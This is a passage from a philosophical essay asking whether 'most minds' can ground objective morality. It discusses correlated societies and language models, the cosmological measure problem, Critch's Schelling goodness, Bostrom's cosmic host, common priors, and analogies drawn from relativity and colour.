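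The categories are also broad. A society could praise all seven behaviours while keeping slaves, if its people did not consider the slaves part of their group and expected them to defer to their superiors. The results are therefore evidence that most human societies value cooperation with some people, but not that most would help a stranger.

Anthropologists have worried since the 1880s that societies are not independent of each other, a concern now called Galton's problem. When Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of customs in different societies, Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had copied their customs from a common source. Curry and his colleagues reduced the problem by using a standard sample that takes one society from each of 60 cultural areas.

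We can estimate how much it matters when some of the problem remains. If any two societies in a sample of *n* have a correlation of *ρ*, the sample gives about as much information about the average as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent societies would. With 60 societies and a correlation of 0.1, this is about 8.7. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2. Adding more societies hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, however large the sample.

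How independent the societies are also depends on what we want to learn. Sixty well-chosen societies can tell us a lot about humans, but they all share an ancestor, a type of brain, a long childhood and a need to live in groups. If we want to learn about the minds evolution produces in general, and we count by species, all 60 societies are part of one observation.

### What language models have in common

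Artificial minds might seem to give us a second case to observe. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent values. They asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for numerical scores for the outcomes that would explain its choices. Larger models chose more consistently, with fewer cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). More capable models also had values more similar to one another's.

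Few people would call some of the models' values moral discoveries. GPT-4o, for example, valued the lives of people from some countries much more than those of people from others. The models' agreement may therefore not be an example of Dai's first alternative, on which minds come to value the same things as they get better at discovering moral facts. If we treat agreement among capable models as evidence of moral truth, we also have to count their agreement on values we dislike.

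A more ordinary explanation for the agreement is that developers train language models on overlapping collections of human writing, often with similar methods, so even models from different companies are closely related. If the correlation between models were 0.8, a hundred of them would give about as much information as 1.25 independent ones. The models aren't independent of the 60 societies either, since they learned about morality from what humans wrote. Forced choices can also make a preference look firmer than it is, because a model that has no preference between the outcomes still has to pick one.

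Campolo claims in the title of an April 2026 essay that language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics "better than you". Even if this is true, knowing about ethics is different from acting on it. A con artist may know exactly what honest people value and still deceive them. Campolo argued earlier that enough knowledge leads conscious agents to act morally, but this argument applies to language models only if they are conscious agents.

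Campolo poses a problem elsewhere that suggests a better test. Suppose it is 1500, and you want to build an artificial intelligence that can explain why witch hunts are a terrible idea, when many people around you support them. If we trained several models only on writing from that time and they all defended witch hunts, we could explain their agreement by the writing. That explanation would be less convincing if they all came to condemn witch hunts for similar reasons, without anyone pushing them in that direction. Likewise, agreement among today's models is more interesting when they also disagree with most of their training text.

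Such a result would still be weaker evidence than independent agreement between species, because the training text may contain traces of a few critics of witch hunts, and the models would have learned to reason from human examples. It would also cover only the kinds of system that companies currently find worth building. Developers select models that are useful and inoffensive, so if most models are polite, that is partly a result of this selection.

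### When everything exists infinitely often

Suppose we could overcome all these limits and survey every mind that exists. If the universe is finite, we could count how many help strangers and how many don't. We would first have to decide what counts as one mind and how to treat copies, but the count would then give a definite result.

This might not work in an infinite universe. According to some theories of *eternal inflation*, space keeps expanding extremely fast in some places and endlessly forms new regions like ours. Anything that can happen in such a region then happens infinitely many times, including kind civilisations and cruel ones. To say which are more common, cosmologists need a rule for comparing infinite collections. Different rules give different answers, and choosing between them is called the *measure problem*.

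A simplified example shows why two reasonable rules can give different answers. Suppose the number of regions grows tenfold every million years. In each region, minds appear after a million years, are cruel for the next million years, and are then kind for 99 million. The number of minds in each region stays constant once they appear.

- If we follow any one region through its history, minds are kind 99% of the time.
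- If we stop the clock at any late moment and count the minds in every region, only about 10% are kind, because for each region old enough to have kind minds there are nine younger ones where the minds are still cruel.

The second answer stays the same however late we stop counting. Every region eventually becomes kind, but new regions form so quickly that most regions are young at any given time. We can't wait for the complete count, because it never ends.

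Cosmologists can reject a rule if it conflicts with what we see. Some versions of stopping the clock give so much weight to young regions that we should expect to find ourselves in a much younger universe than the one we observe, and most cosmologists consider this a good reason to give them up. We could use whichever rule survives such tests to weight minds, but the tests show only which rule makes good predictions about what observers will see. Both answers in the example describe the same civilisations, and we could not learn from observation whether the 99% or the 10% matters for ethics.

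## Letting the need for coordination choose the weighting

Observation can't tell us which weighting of minds matters for ethics, but minds that needed to agree on a weighting might all settle on the same one, even if they could never talk to each other. We could then use the weighting they would agree on, without anyone having to choose it for them.

### Agreeing without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. In one of his informal experiments, published in 1960, two people each name heads or tails and win a prize only if they both name the same one. Matching on tails would win the same prize, yet 36 of 42 people chose heads. Heads was the Schelling point (or focal point), the answer they expected each other to give.

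The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, asks readers to imagine that they have agreed to meet someone in Paris tomorrow but haven't settled where or when. Most would probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. They can be more confident in that choice if the phone network is down, both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. With this *common knowledge*, each can be sure that the other is playing the same guessing game. If ten random strangers join, the most common choice becomes easier to predict. When walking across Paris is a nuisance, more people also take part because of the extra confidence, which makes everyone more confident. Critch calls this the *Schelling participation effect*.

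Which option stands out depends on who is playing. One of Critch's commenters, who had lived in Paris for most of their life, first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the point from which France measures its roads. The commenter then asked a language model, which chose the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. When Schelling asked people in New Haven where they would meet in New York, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Another commenter suggests the Empire State Building for a meeting with arbitrary humans, because tourists have heard of it.

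### Norms between civilisations that never meet

In 2023, Critch applied similar reasoning to civilisations that can never affect each other. Cooperation between them would be *acausal*, meaning that it doesn't rely on either causing the other to do anything. In the usual story, two civilisations simulate each other and strike a bargain. For example, one that cares about animals makes some paperclips, and one that loves paperclips treats some animals well in return. Critch thinks it would be more efficient to work out which norms a great many civilisations would support, and follow those. Critch calls this *acausal normalcy*. The norms would probably include respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or visiting an inhabited planet.

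This looks circular if each civilisation supports a norm only because the others do. Critch's answer relies on a result in mathematical logic called Payor's lemma. Write □*x* for "*x* is provable". If we can prove

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*

then we can also prove *x*. Let *x* be "everyone supports the norm". The assumption is then that everyone will support the norm if there is a proof that its being provable would guarantee their support. The argument takes a few steps:

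1. If *x* is true, then "□*x* → *x*" is true as well, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. So if *x* is provable, "□*x* → *x*" is provable.
3. By assumption, *x* is true if "□*x* → *x*" is provable. Together with step 2, this proves "□*x* → *x*".
4. Since we have just proved "□*x* → *x*", it is provable, and the assumption gives us *x*.

So agents can support a norm because of each other without waiting forever for someone else to go first. But the lemma works for any *x* that satisfies the assumption. If everyone were disposed in the same way to support a norm of obeying the strongest, we could prove that they would all support that norm too. Something else has to determine which norms agents are disposed to support.

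### Schelling goodness

In the 2026 essay, Critch proposes a way to find such norms. A population's *Schelling answer* to a question such as "Is stealing good or bad?" is the most common answer its members would give if they answered separately and it were common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. The *cosmic* Schelling answer is the Schelling answer for a population containing all plausible intelligent civilisations. Critch stresses that calling something Schelling-good is different from calling it good.

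Critch argues that the cosmic Schelling answer for stealing is "bad". Stealing here means violating an agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that makes control over resources less predictable. Calling it "bad" means that it counts against an act, though other considerations might outweigh it. Members of a civilisation, groups of members, and groups of groups can't carry out complex plans unless they have some idea of what resources they will control. It is much harder to imagine a flourishing civilisation that officially endorses stealing than one that officially condemns it. Very different minds could notice this asymmetry and expect others to notice it, so they would expect each other to answer "bad".

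People can give the Schelling answer that favors a norm without obeying the norm themselves. Critch has known communities where "bad" was clearly the Schelling answer to whether premarital sex was good or bad, even though most people were having it. Critch also considers a norm that 1% of the population follows to some extent, while 99% follow no norm on the matter and almost nobody follows the opposite one. The 1% could still determine the Schelling answer if people can easily work out that their norm is more useful. A large majority can therefore answer in favor of a norm in this game even when hardly any of them value what it protects.

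Coordination also hides how close a question is. Suppose everyone knows that minds with 55% of the weight would call an act bad if asked directly. In the game, everyone then has a reason to answer "bad", and agreement could rise to 100%. If everyone instead knew that those minds had 45% of the weight, everyone could answer "good". Agreement could be unanimous under either weighting, so it gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

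### Which civilisations count

Critch's argument about stealing already relies on weighting civilisations by population, so norms that help civilisations grow get more support. Suppose nine civilisations with a billion members each endorse raiding their neighbours, and one with 100 billion members condemns it. Then 90% of civilisations endorse raiding, but about 92% of all members belong to the one that condemns it.

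One commenter objected that a civilisation that robs only outsiders would find Critch's question unnatural. It would ask separately about stealing from members and stealing from outsiders, and expect the Schelling answers to be "bad" and "good". Critch replied that stealing from outsiders is still stealing within the larger system that contains both groups, and that such systems also do better without it. The same commenter suspected Critch of choosing a population of civilisations like ours. If we weight by resources, the commenter thought, Critch gives too little weight to bacteria and to "singletons that have eaten their planet of origin". (A *singleton* is a single agent that controls an entire world.)

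Wei Dai described a civilisation of this kind, made up of countless agents all aligned to one central superintelligence. It might treat its members the way Dai often treats AI agents that are doing a programming task badly, by shutting them down and taking back the resources they were using. If it had also taken over its planet by conquest, it might think that stealing is good because asking for permission wastes resources, or it might never consider stealing a moral issue. Critch answered that if the centre intervenes constantly, it would be more natural to call the whole system one agent, which isn't stealing from anyone. That seems reasonable, but it supports Dai's broader point that the question matters to us because of how our civilisation works, and that a population made up mostly of singletons might have little use for it.

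### Votes, joules and bargaining power

Civilisations could also agree on a compromise between their values. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in 2017 under the name *multiverse-wide cooperation*. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with reducing suffering, discusses heuristics for it. The proposal assumes that a large enough universe contains many agents who reason as you do but value different things. If you decide to promote only your own values, that is evidence that they have decided to promote only theirs. Suppose that you and a distant agent can each produce either 3 units of what you value, or 2 units of that and 2 of what the other values. You each get 3 units if you both choose the first option, and 4 if you both choose the second. Many decision theorists would still choose the first, because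 your choice does not *cause* the distant agent to do anything.

In such a compromise, a value system counts for more if more of these correlated agents hold it and if they can do more for others. Suppose 60 agents care about art and have one unit of resources each, while 40 care about relieving suffering and have three units each. The agents who care about art are 60% of the total, but those who care about relieving suffering have 120 of the 180 units, or two thirds. If we weight the compromise by resources, an agent with no resources gets no weight, and neither does one that doesn't reason about cooperation in this way. Their interests matter only if somebody in the compromise cares about them.

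The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, places such agreements at the top of a hierarchy of norms. Families and professions have their own norms within those of a larger society, and the whole cosmos might have norms too. These would come from the *cosmic host*, his term for whichever beings' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be advanced civilisations, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. They might agree because some of them eventually meet, because they can predict each other's choices, or because some control others. Bostrom guesses that their norms would favour cooperation and modesty. He suggests that cooperating with "the great unknown" is one good reason to save a bumblebee that strays into your house.

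Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, lists several ways to distribute influence over these norms, including one vote per person, country, civilisation, joule of free energy or computing operation, or extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations. He thinks we shouldn't pick the scheme we find fairest and insist on it if the cosmic order uses another. If a host exists and has settled on a scheme, this approach yields a definite weighting. But we don't know what that weighting is, and Bostrom allows that cosmic norms might reflect preferences weighted by power, in which case the weighting would depend on which civilisations had become powerful.

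### Knowing who the others are

People can find each other in Paris because they already know something about Paris and about each other. Minds with no shared history can't predict what most minds will answer unless they first have beliefs about which other minds exist and what they are like. They therefore need a prior over minds before they can find a focal point, and that prior is the weighting that coordination was supposed to supply.

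Critch suggests a way to make the choice of prior matter less. The procedure starts with any distribution *D* over minds that seems suitably general. The next step is to average the distributions that the minds in *D* would themselves consider suitably general, which gives a new distribution, *D*′. This step is then repeated to see what distributions result.

In some cases this works well. Suppose there are two types of mind, kind and cruel. Kind minds use a distribution that is 80% kind, and cruel minds use one that is 40% kind. If *D* is 10% kind, then *D*′ is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44% kind, the next distribution is about 58% kind, and the sequence approaches two thirds. It approaches two thirds from any starting point, so the result depends only on what the minds believe about each other and not on our choice of *D*.

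But suppose every kind mind believes only in kind minds and every cruel mind only in cruel ones. Averaging then changes nothing, so we still have whatever *D* we chose.

A commenter also worried that solipsists (here, minds that think they are the entire population) could take over. Suppose *D* contains 99% cosmopolitans, who give solipsists 10% of the weight, and 1% solipsists, who give themselves all of it. Each round leaves the cosmopolitans with 90% of their previous share, so they fall to 89.1%, then to 80.2%, and lose their majority in the seventh round. Critch replied that civilisations do better when their members recognise that others exist and are useful, so solipsism is not a norm that helps them grow. This is a good reason to expect few solipsists, but in this example they would take over even if *D* contained none, because the cosmopolitans give them some weight and they never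 give any back. With an infinite list of kinds of mind, the process might never settle, like Müller's random walk between universal machines.

A commenter on Critch's short posts makes a similar proposal, an "interdimensional council of cosmopolitanisms" made up of minds that care about minds unlike themselves. The commenter builds it with two filters. In the first, we start with the cosmopolitan minds we find natural to imagine, then consider the minds *they* would think important to imagine, and so on, until we have covered as much of the space of minds as possible. In the second, we pick out a moral coalition from these minds and look for the moral principles its members agree on. The commenter wants the council to include even bacteria and individual neurons, and admits that the idea fails if the first filter excludes too much.

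Another participant replied that the council still excludes many minds. Solipsists and sadists, for example, don't seem to qualify. It wouldn't be surprising if minds selected for their concern for others agreed that we should be concerned for others. As with Campbell's benevolent spectator, much of the council's morality comes from its entry requirements. The council also starts with minds that humans find natural to imagine, and a chain of minds imagining other minds may never reach some possible minds.

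### Do all minds start with the same beliefs?

Game theorists often avoid this problem with the *common prior assumption*, that all players begin with the same prior and their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Two card players, for example, might agree on the odds before the deal and disagree once they have seen their own hands. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior, and the probabilities they now assign to an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. So minds with a common prior and common knowledge of each other's estimates could not disagree about how likely an unknown mind is to be kind.

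The economist Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that rationality does not require a common prior. The standard theory of rational choice allows people to have different probabilities, much as it allows them to have different tastes. Shared evidence can bring their opinions together, but only if they get enough of it. This is a serious problem for minds that can't observe each other, since they may share little evidence.

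Another economist, Faruk Gul, questioned in 1998 what the assumption means. It makes sense for card players, who were in the same position before the deal. In many other situations, the players simply have different beliefs, and the earlier stage at which they had no private information and shared a prior exists only in the model. Humans and distant aliens have presumably never been in the same state of ignorance. If we imagined them behind a veil, not yet knowing which minds they would turn out to be, we would need a prior over those possible minds.

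A defender of Schelling goodness can reply that a focal point doesn't require a common prior. Two tourists can both go to the Eiffel Tower even if one thinks 60% of visitors would choose it and the other thinks 95% would. Similarly, suppose three minds estimate that 60%, 75% and 95% of the population is inclined to call stealing bad. If each also expects the others' estimates to be above half, they can all answer "bad". Along these lines, Critch guesses with more than 50% confidence that "stealing is bad" will be the Schelling norm for whatever distribution a reader honestly considers general, and for *D*′ and the distributions that follow.

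This is the best reply available, and it amounts to a claim about the majority that holds under every participant's prior. But it gives the three minds a shared answer without a shared weighting. They still disagree about how common each kind of mind is, so they might give different answers to a more evenly balanced question, such as whether to make large sacrifices for strangers. A fourth mind that estimates 40% may answer "good" even to the question about stealing. Minds without any contact could also go on forever wrongly believing that they had coordinated, whereas people who go to different places in Paris find out that they have failed to meet.

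### Moral reasons and strategic ones

Even if all minds found the same focal point, it might have nothing to do with moral truth. Heads isn't a better answer than tails, although most people choose it. Dai excluded bargains from his first alternative for a similar reason.

Schelling answers are also poor evidence of moral truth. We can learn from the majority in an ordinary poll if the respondents are competent and independent, because they tell us what they think. Players in a Schelling game instead tell us what they expect others to say. A mind that had good reasons to reject the popular answer would still give it, so a million identical answers might reflect a single simple argument that everyone expected everyone else to notice.

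Bostrom describes three ways in which we could still have moral reasons to follow cosmic norms. First, if the host knows much more than we do, it may also know more about morality. This could justify deferring to the host's considered opinions, but a compromise between its members might not match what any of them believes. Second, we ordinarily have moral reasons to respect others' wishes. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to get your way. But this assumes that we should be considerate to other passengers, which is the sort of claim that agreement between minds was supposed to establish.

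The third possibility is that cosmic norms, or idealised versions of them, are part of what morality *is*. Bostrom sees a danger in treating morality as a product of norms, because powerful individuals have more say in forming them. He answers that norms protecting the weak can still arise, for instance because some of the powerful care about the weak. He also suggests that "wrong" in our language might always refer to what *our* norms condemn. If we had developed the norm that might makes right, people would have used the word differently, but trampling on the powerless would still have been wrong. This makes morality depend less on who happens to win, but only by giving our own norms a special status.

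One of Critch's commenters claimed that the cosmic Schelling answer about exploiting powerless beings is "good". Critch disagreed, though with less confidence than about stealing. Most beings would want some insurance in case they become powerless themselves, so they would favour a norm of mercy and expect others to favour it too.

The value of this insurance depends on the risk of losing power. Suppose a civilisation gains 5 units by exploiting the powerless while it is powerful, and would lose 100 if it became powerless and others exploited it. On self-interest alone, a norm of mercy is worth having only if the chance of becoming powerless is above 5/105, or about 5%. A singleton that is certain to keep its power has no use for insurance, so any reason it has to be merciful must come from elsewhere.

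## Whether a result that depends on a weighting can be objective

Many people would say that such a singleton still ought to be merciful, whatever it stands to gain, and they would mean that its duty is objective. Whether a majority of possible minds could support such a duty depends on what "objective" means and on whether the stated conclusion mentions the weighting.

### Four senses of "objective"

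In ethics, calling a claim "objective" usually means that it is stance-independent. The word can also mean that the claim is *invariant* (it stays true however we describe its subject), *non-arbitrary* (it doesn't rest on a choice that could just as well have gone another way), or accepted by everyone who considers it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick based a theory of objectivity on invariance in *Invariances* (2001). *Objectivity as Independence* (Reutlinger 2021) quotes his definition: "an objective fact is one that is invariant under all admissible transformations". For example, a bottle keeps its shape when we turn or move it, so its shape is an objective fact. According to the philosopher Colin McGinn, who reviewed *Invariances* in The New York Review of Books, Nozick thought that invariance also explains why we can reach objective facts from different angles, why we can agree about them,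 and why they don't depend on what we believe or hope.

If Nozick were right, the four senses would usually occur together, but his critics give examples in which they don't. Reutlinger points out that his political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars, but that doesn't make them objective. McGinn adds that denting and repainting an object without moving it changes its shape and colour but not its position, yet its position is no more objective than its shape. So whether something counts as objective depends heavily on which transformations are admissible. McGinn also thinks truth doesn't require people to be alike, since a redwood would be taller than a blade of grass even if human beings had nothing in common.

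### A plain fact about a weighting

Suppose helpers have 60% of the weight under some weighting W. The sentence "most agents help, relative to W" then counts as objective in all four senses.

Such a result depends on minds in one way, because it is about what agents would do, but people's opinions about the count can't change it. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, warns that if realism about a subject always required independence from minds, nobody could be a realist about psychology. He would call anyone a moral realist who thinks that moral judgements can be true and often are.

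The sentence is also invariant, as long as we keep W the same when we change the description. We saw that 60% of agents help if every ratio of concern for a stranger has equal weight, but only 43% do if every fraction of total concern has equal weight. These figures don't conflict once we name the weighting, because weighting the ratios equally means weighting the fractions unequally, with four times as much weight per unit at the top of the scale as at the bottom. That weighting gives 60% under either description.

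The weighting W may be arbitrary, but the sentence includes it explicitly, just as a length in metres includes a unit that someone chose. Anyone who knows the facts and can do the arithmetic, including Caligula, will agree that the sentence is true.

If "most agents help, relative to W" is objectively true, then so is "most agents refuse, relative to V" for some other weighting V, as long as at least one possible agent refuses. The two claims are compatible, but a person deciding whether to help needs a conclusion without "relative to W". The question is therefore whether we are justified in leaving those words out.

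We often leave out such words, as when we say "it's raining" without naming a place or "the film starts at eight" without naming a time zone. This is harmless when the context makes clear which place or time zone we mean, or when the claim would be true for any of them.

### Seconds, metres and the interval

Einstein's special theory of relativity showed that people had been leaving out something important when they talked about time. Suppose a moving lamp flashes twice, and an observer finds that the flashes are 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds apart (a light-second is the distance that light travels in a second). An observer who moves along with the lamp finds them 4 seconds apart and in the same place. Someone who moves past the first observer at the same speed in the opposite direction finds them 8.5 seconds and 7.5 light-seconds apart. All three observers get the same value for

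(time)² − (distance)²

which is 25 − 9, then 16 − 0, then 72.25 − 56.25, or 16 each time. Physicists call this quantity the *interval*. Time and distance vary with the observer's frame of reference, but the interval does not.

Ethics could have the same structure. In *Some Unattractive Meta-Ethical Positions, Free to a Good Home* (Notebooks, 2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi lists views that he finds missing from the literature, including one modelled on relativity. On this view, some statements that use ethical terms are true in every valid ethical system, but none of these are about what is right or wrong. Shalizi suggests that they might only concern how ethical claims must relate to each other.

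It is easy to find claims about possible minds that hold under every weighting. For example, agents that care about something beyond themselves always have at least as much weight as agents that reduce suffering impartially, because the first group includes the second. But such claims are compatible with almost any answer to whether one should help a stranger.

Shalizi notices a weakness in his own comparison, since times and distances are objective facts within a given frame of reference. McGinn makes a similar objection to Nozick. Time depends on the frame but not on anyone's mind, and everyone can agree about what a clock moving at a given speed will show. This should encourage someone who defends majority claims, because a fact can then be relative without being subjective. The share of helpers relative to a weighting W could be as objective as a duration.

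But we can usually leave the frame out because a traveller who asks how long her journey will take is moving in a particular way, and her motion determines the frame in which her watch keeps time. A mind has no similar connection to one weighting of all the other minds, unless we count its own standards. Physics also provides a rule that converts one frame's measurements into another's, given only their relative velocity. By contrast, if we know that helpers have 60% of the weight under W, we can infer almost nothing about their share under V unless we also know how V weights the individual agents.

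### Who sees green correctly

Colour is a closer comparison, because many philosophers think that an object's colour depends on how it affects minds. On their view, grass is green because it would look green to normal observers in standard conditions. Hardin (1984), in *Are ‘Scientific’ Objects Coloured?*, thinks that a physicalist who believes that anything has a colour must accept some view of this kind. Blue things don't share a physical property that could be their blueness. The sky is blue because air scatters sunlight, a sapphire because electrons move from iron to titanium, and the star Sirius because of its temperature.

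Hardin argues, however, that we can't say who the normal observers are without making an arbitrary choice. His main example is *unique green*, a green with no trace of yellow or blue. When people with normal vision use a device to select it from the spectrum, they choose a wavelength of around 503 nanometres (billionths of a metre), but their choices can be as much as 10 nanometres higher or lower. Each person makes the same choice when tested again, so carelessness doesn't explain the differences. Light of 505 nanometres could look purely green to Jones, yellowish to Smith and bluish to Adams. If the light must have one definite shade, one of them must be right, but nothing seems to determine which.

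Taking an average doesn't solve this. In a later essay, Munsell's *Three Concepts of Color*, Hardin calls the normal observer a statistical concept. He quotes a rough estimate by the colour scientist Ralph Evans that if a perfectly average observer judged two samples to be an exact match, about 90% of people would be dissatisfied with it. A few women, who are abnormal only in the sense that they are rare, also have a fourth type of colour receptor and see differences that most people miss.

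Ordinary colour words work for different observers because they are broad. Jones, Smith and Adams will all call grass green, even if they see its colour slightly differently. The claim that most minds care about something beyond themselves might likewise hold under many weightings because it is broad. Industry needs more precision, so an international commission invented an artificial "Standard Observer". Hardin says that this is useful for judging whether two samples match but useless for judging whether one of them is a yellowish red.

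Allen, in *In Defence of Natural Daylight*, gives the best reason to think that some choices of this kind are not arbitrary. His argument is about lighting, not differences between observers. A lemon and a pair of jeans reflect the same share of light at 510 nanometres, so we couldn't tell them apart by colour under a pure green light of that wavelength. Daylight contains every visible wavelength in roughly equal amounts, so differences in the light that reaches our eyes are due to the object and not the light source. If an object's colour depends on how its surface reflects light, as Allen assumes, we have a good reason to trust daylight more than candles or fluorescent tubes.

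The reason works because the surface reflects light in a certain way whatever lamp we use. A weighting of minds could have a similar advantage if it revealed moral facts that didn't depend on the weighting. But then we would be using agreement as evidence of those facts, and we would already need to know something about them to tell which weighting reveals them.

Even "equal amounts" depends on whether we describe light by wavelength or by frequency. A light with equal energy at every visible wavelength has about three times as much energy per unit of frequency at the red end as at the violet end. This is the same problem as the cube factory. Allen's other requirement, that the light must include the whole visible spectrum, is the same under both descriptions.

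Watkins and Shech (2025) argue in *The Metaphysics of Color* that objects have their colours independently of how anyone experiences them, a view they describe as a minority opinion. If they are right, we can say what colour is without defining normal observers. A traditional moral realist can likewise say that cruelty is wrong without weighting any minds.

### One dissenter is enough

Including the whole spectrum means giving every possible agent some weight. If we require nothing else of a weighting, accepting only the majority claims that are true under every such weighting is far too demanding, although it would let us avoid defending a choice between equal shares, simplicity and population.

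Suppose at least one agent, *d*, doesn't do *X*. Take any weighting *w* that gives every agent some weight, and define a new weighting *v*:

*v*(*d*) = 0.6

*v*(*a*) = 0.4 × *w*(*a*) / (1 − *w*(*d*)) for every other agent *a*

The other agents keep their proportions but now share 40% of the weight. Every agent still has some weight and the total is still 1, so *v* is allowed. Agents that do *X* have at most 40% of the weight, so the majority claim is false under *v*. If nobody dissents, agents that do *X* have 100% under every weighting. A majority claim is therefore robust in this sense only if every agent does *X*.

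For example, if 999,999 out of a million agents help and every agent has equal weight, the helpers have 99.9999% of the total, but under *v* the one refuser has 60%. The universal machine that favours a chosen string relied on the same trick, but this argument is more general because it doesn't involve programs.

Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the dependence on a weighting. Even "at least 1% of agents help" fails if we give a refuser 99.5% of the weight. The only facts that don't depend on the weighting are whether everyone does *X*, whether someone does, and whether nobody does, which we can establish without one. If minds vary continuously, we can't give each one a positive weight. We would have to require positive weights for certain regions of possible minds instead, and a single region of dissenters would then be enough to make the claim fail under some weighting.

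So a majority short of unanimity can be robust only if we restrict the weightings. The theorems about goals, for example, require an agent's weight to stay the same when we relabel the outcomes it cares about, which excludes many weightings like *v*.

A restriction on the weighting can be fairly weak and still be useful. Suppose we agree on how to distribute 70% of the total weight and let critics distribute the other 30% however they like. If helpers have 80% of the agreed part, they have at least 0.7 × 80% = 56% of the total, so they keep their majority whatever the critics choose. If they have only 70% of the agreed part, their share of the total could fall to 49%. A group that has a majority under several weightings also has one under every average of them. Among the eight policies, for example, agents that help at least one stranger had at least 63.6% of the weight under all three weightings,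 so they have at least that much under any average. But someone still has to defend the part we agree on, or the three weightings we start with.

### Which weightings to allow

Appealing to natural properties could exclude weightings that favour agents who "helm", but it doesn't seem to favour kindness over cruelty. A more promising approach is to ask what morality is for. McGinn quotes Nozick's answer, that the function of ethics is to coordinate our actions with those of others for mutual benefit, beyond what evolved instincts already achieve. If so, we could allow only weightings that concentrate on minds that can take part in this cooperation. Caligula would count for little, because nobody benefits from cooperating with him.

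McGinn doubts that ethics has a function in any interesting sense, and asks whether physics or art has one. Even if ethics does have a function, mutual benefit may not support the rules we expect. A critic in the Mises Review wonders why rules that require aggression against strangers shouldn't also belong to an objective ethics, since a close-knit group that preyed on others might have done well in evolution. The critic thinks Nozick might answer that such rules don't generalise. Nozick also sees a kind of invariance in ethical truths, and mentions the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would want them to treat us. Although "My tribe may raid yours" becomes a different rule if the tribes change places, "Every tribe may raid outsiders" stays the same.

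This restriction also depends on someone's purpose. Hardin similarly says that the right lighting for colours depends on what we want to see. If we wanted morality to protect those who can never benefit us, such as many animals, we would not restrict the weighting to potential partners.

We might instead accept that several weightings are reasonable and that we have no reason to prefer one of them. Philosophers have a method for this called *supervaluation*, which they often use for vague words. No exact number of hairs marks where a man stops being bald, but there are many acceptable places to draw the line. Under supervaluation, "he is bald" is true if true for every acceptable line, false if false for every one, and otherwise neither.

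Suppose the three weightings of the eight policies are the acceptable ones. Then "most agents help at least one stranger" is true because it holds under all three, and "most agents always refuse" is false because it fails under all three. "Most agents treat all three strangers alike" holds only under the weighting by program length, so it is neither true nor false. If morality depended on that claim, there would be no fact about what morality requires.

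Supervaluation is an attractive way to state a modest moral claim because it lets us drop "relative to W" without pretending that one weighting is correct. But it doesn't determine which weightings are acceptable. Ordinary usage rules out absurd boundaries for "bald", since no competent speaker applies the word to a man with a full head of hair. We have no established practice of counting possible minds that could rule out weightings in the same way. If we accept every weighting that gives each agent some weight, supervaluation makes a majority claim true only when the agents are unanimous.

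Reutlinger's own account of objectivity, which is about scientific evidence rather than morality, offers a defender a less strict standard. He replaces Nozick's invariance with independence, and says that a fact is always independent *of* something, within a range of alternatives that someone has to specify. An experimental result is objective relative to two scientists if each of them would have got it, and it is independent of more things if a third scientist with a different method would have got it too. By analogy, a majority claim that holds under twenty weightings is more objective than one that holds under only three of them. McGinn, unlike Hopster, would object that a fact is either objective or not.

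We can make such comparisons only when one range of weightings includes the other. Reutlinger also requires that no evidence undermine the result. Agreement among twenty weightings that all favour cooperative minds would mean little, just as repeating an experiment successfully means little if the second laboratory uses a method known to be unreliable.

### Why priors don't ruin science

A realist can reply that these standards would make science subjective too. Scientists also need priors, different priors lead to different conclusions from the same data, and there is no agreed way to choose among them. If physics can be objective despite this, perhaps ethics can be too.

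A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 helps to explain why scientists can tolerate different priors. It concerns Ann and Bob, who watch the same endless stream of data and update their beliefs correctly. In the version given in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, if Ann assigns a nonzero probability to every event that Bob does, then Bob assigns probability 1 to their forecasts of the entire future converging. If the same condition holds in reverse, Ann does too. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) summarises the mutual condition as agreement on what events are possible.

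Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Bob is 99% sure that it favours heads, and Ann is 99% sure that it favours tails. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Ann is now 97% sure that the coin favours heads, and Bob is almost certain. At first, Ann gave the next toss about a 40% chance of landing heads and Bob gave it about 60%, but their estimates now differ by less than one percentage point.

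Science doesn't completely escape the problem of the stubborn dissenter. Carol starts with only one chance in a million that the coin favours heads, so after the same 100 tosses she still thinks this is only about 0.3% likely. Whatever the evidence so far, someone could start with a prior that gives every hypothesis some weight and still remain unconvinced. So if we allow every such prior, a scientific conclusion is no more robust than a majority of minds. But if the coin keeps landing heads 60% of the time, Carol will be about 92% sure after 200 tosses that it favours heads, and only someone who gave that hypothesis no chance at all could remain unconvinced forever.

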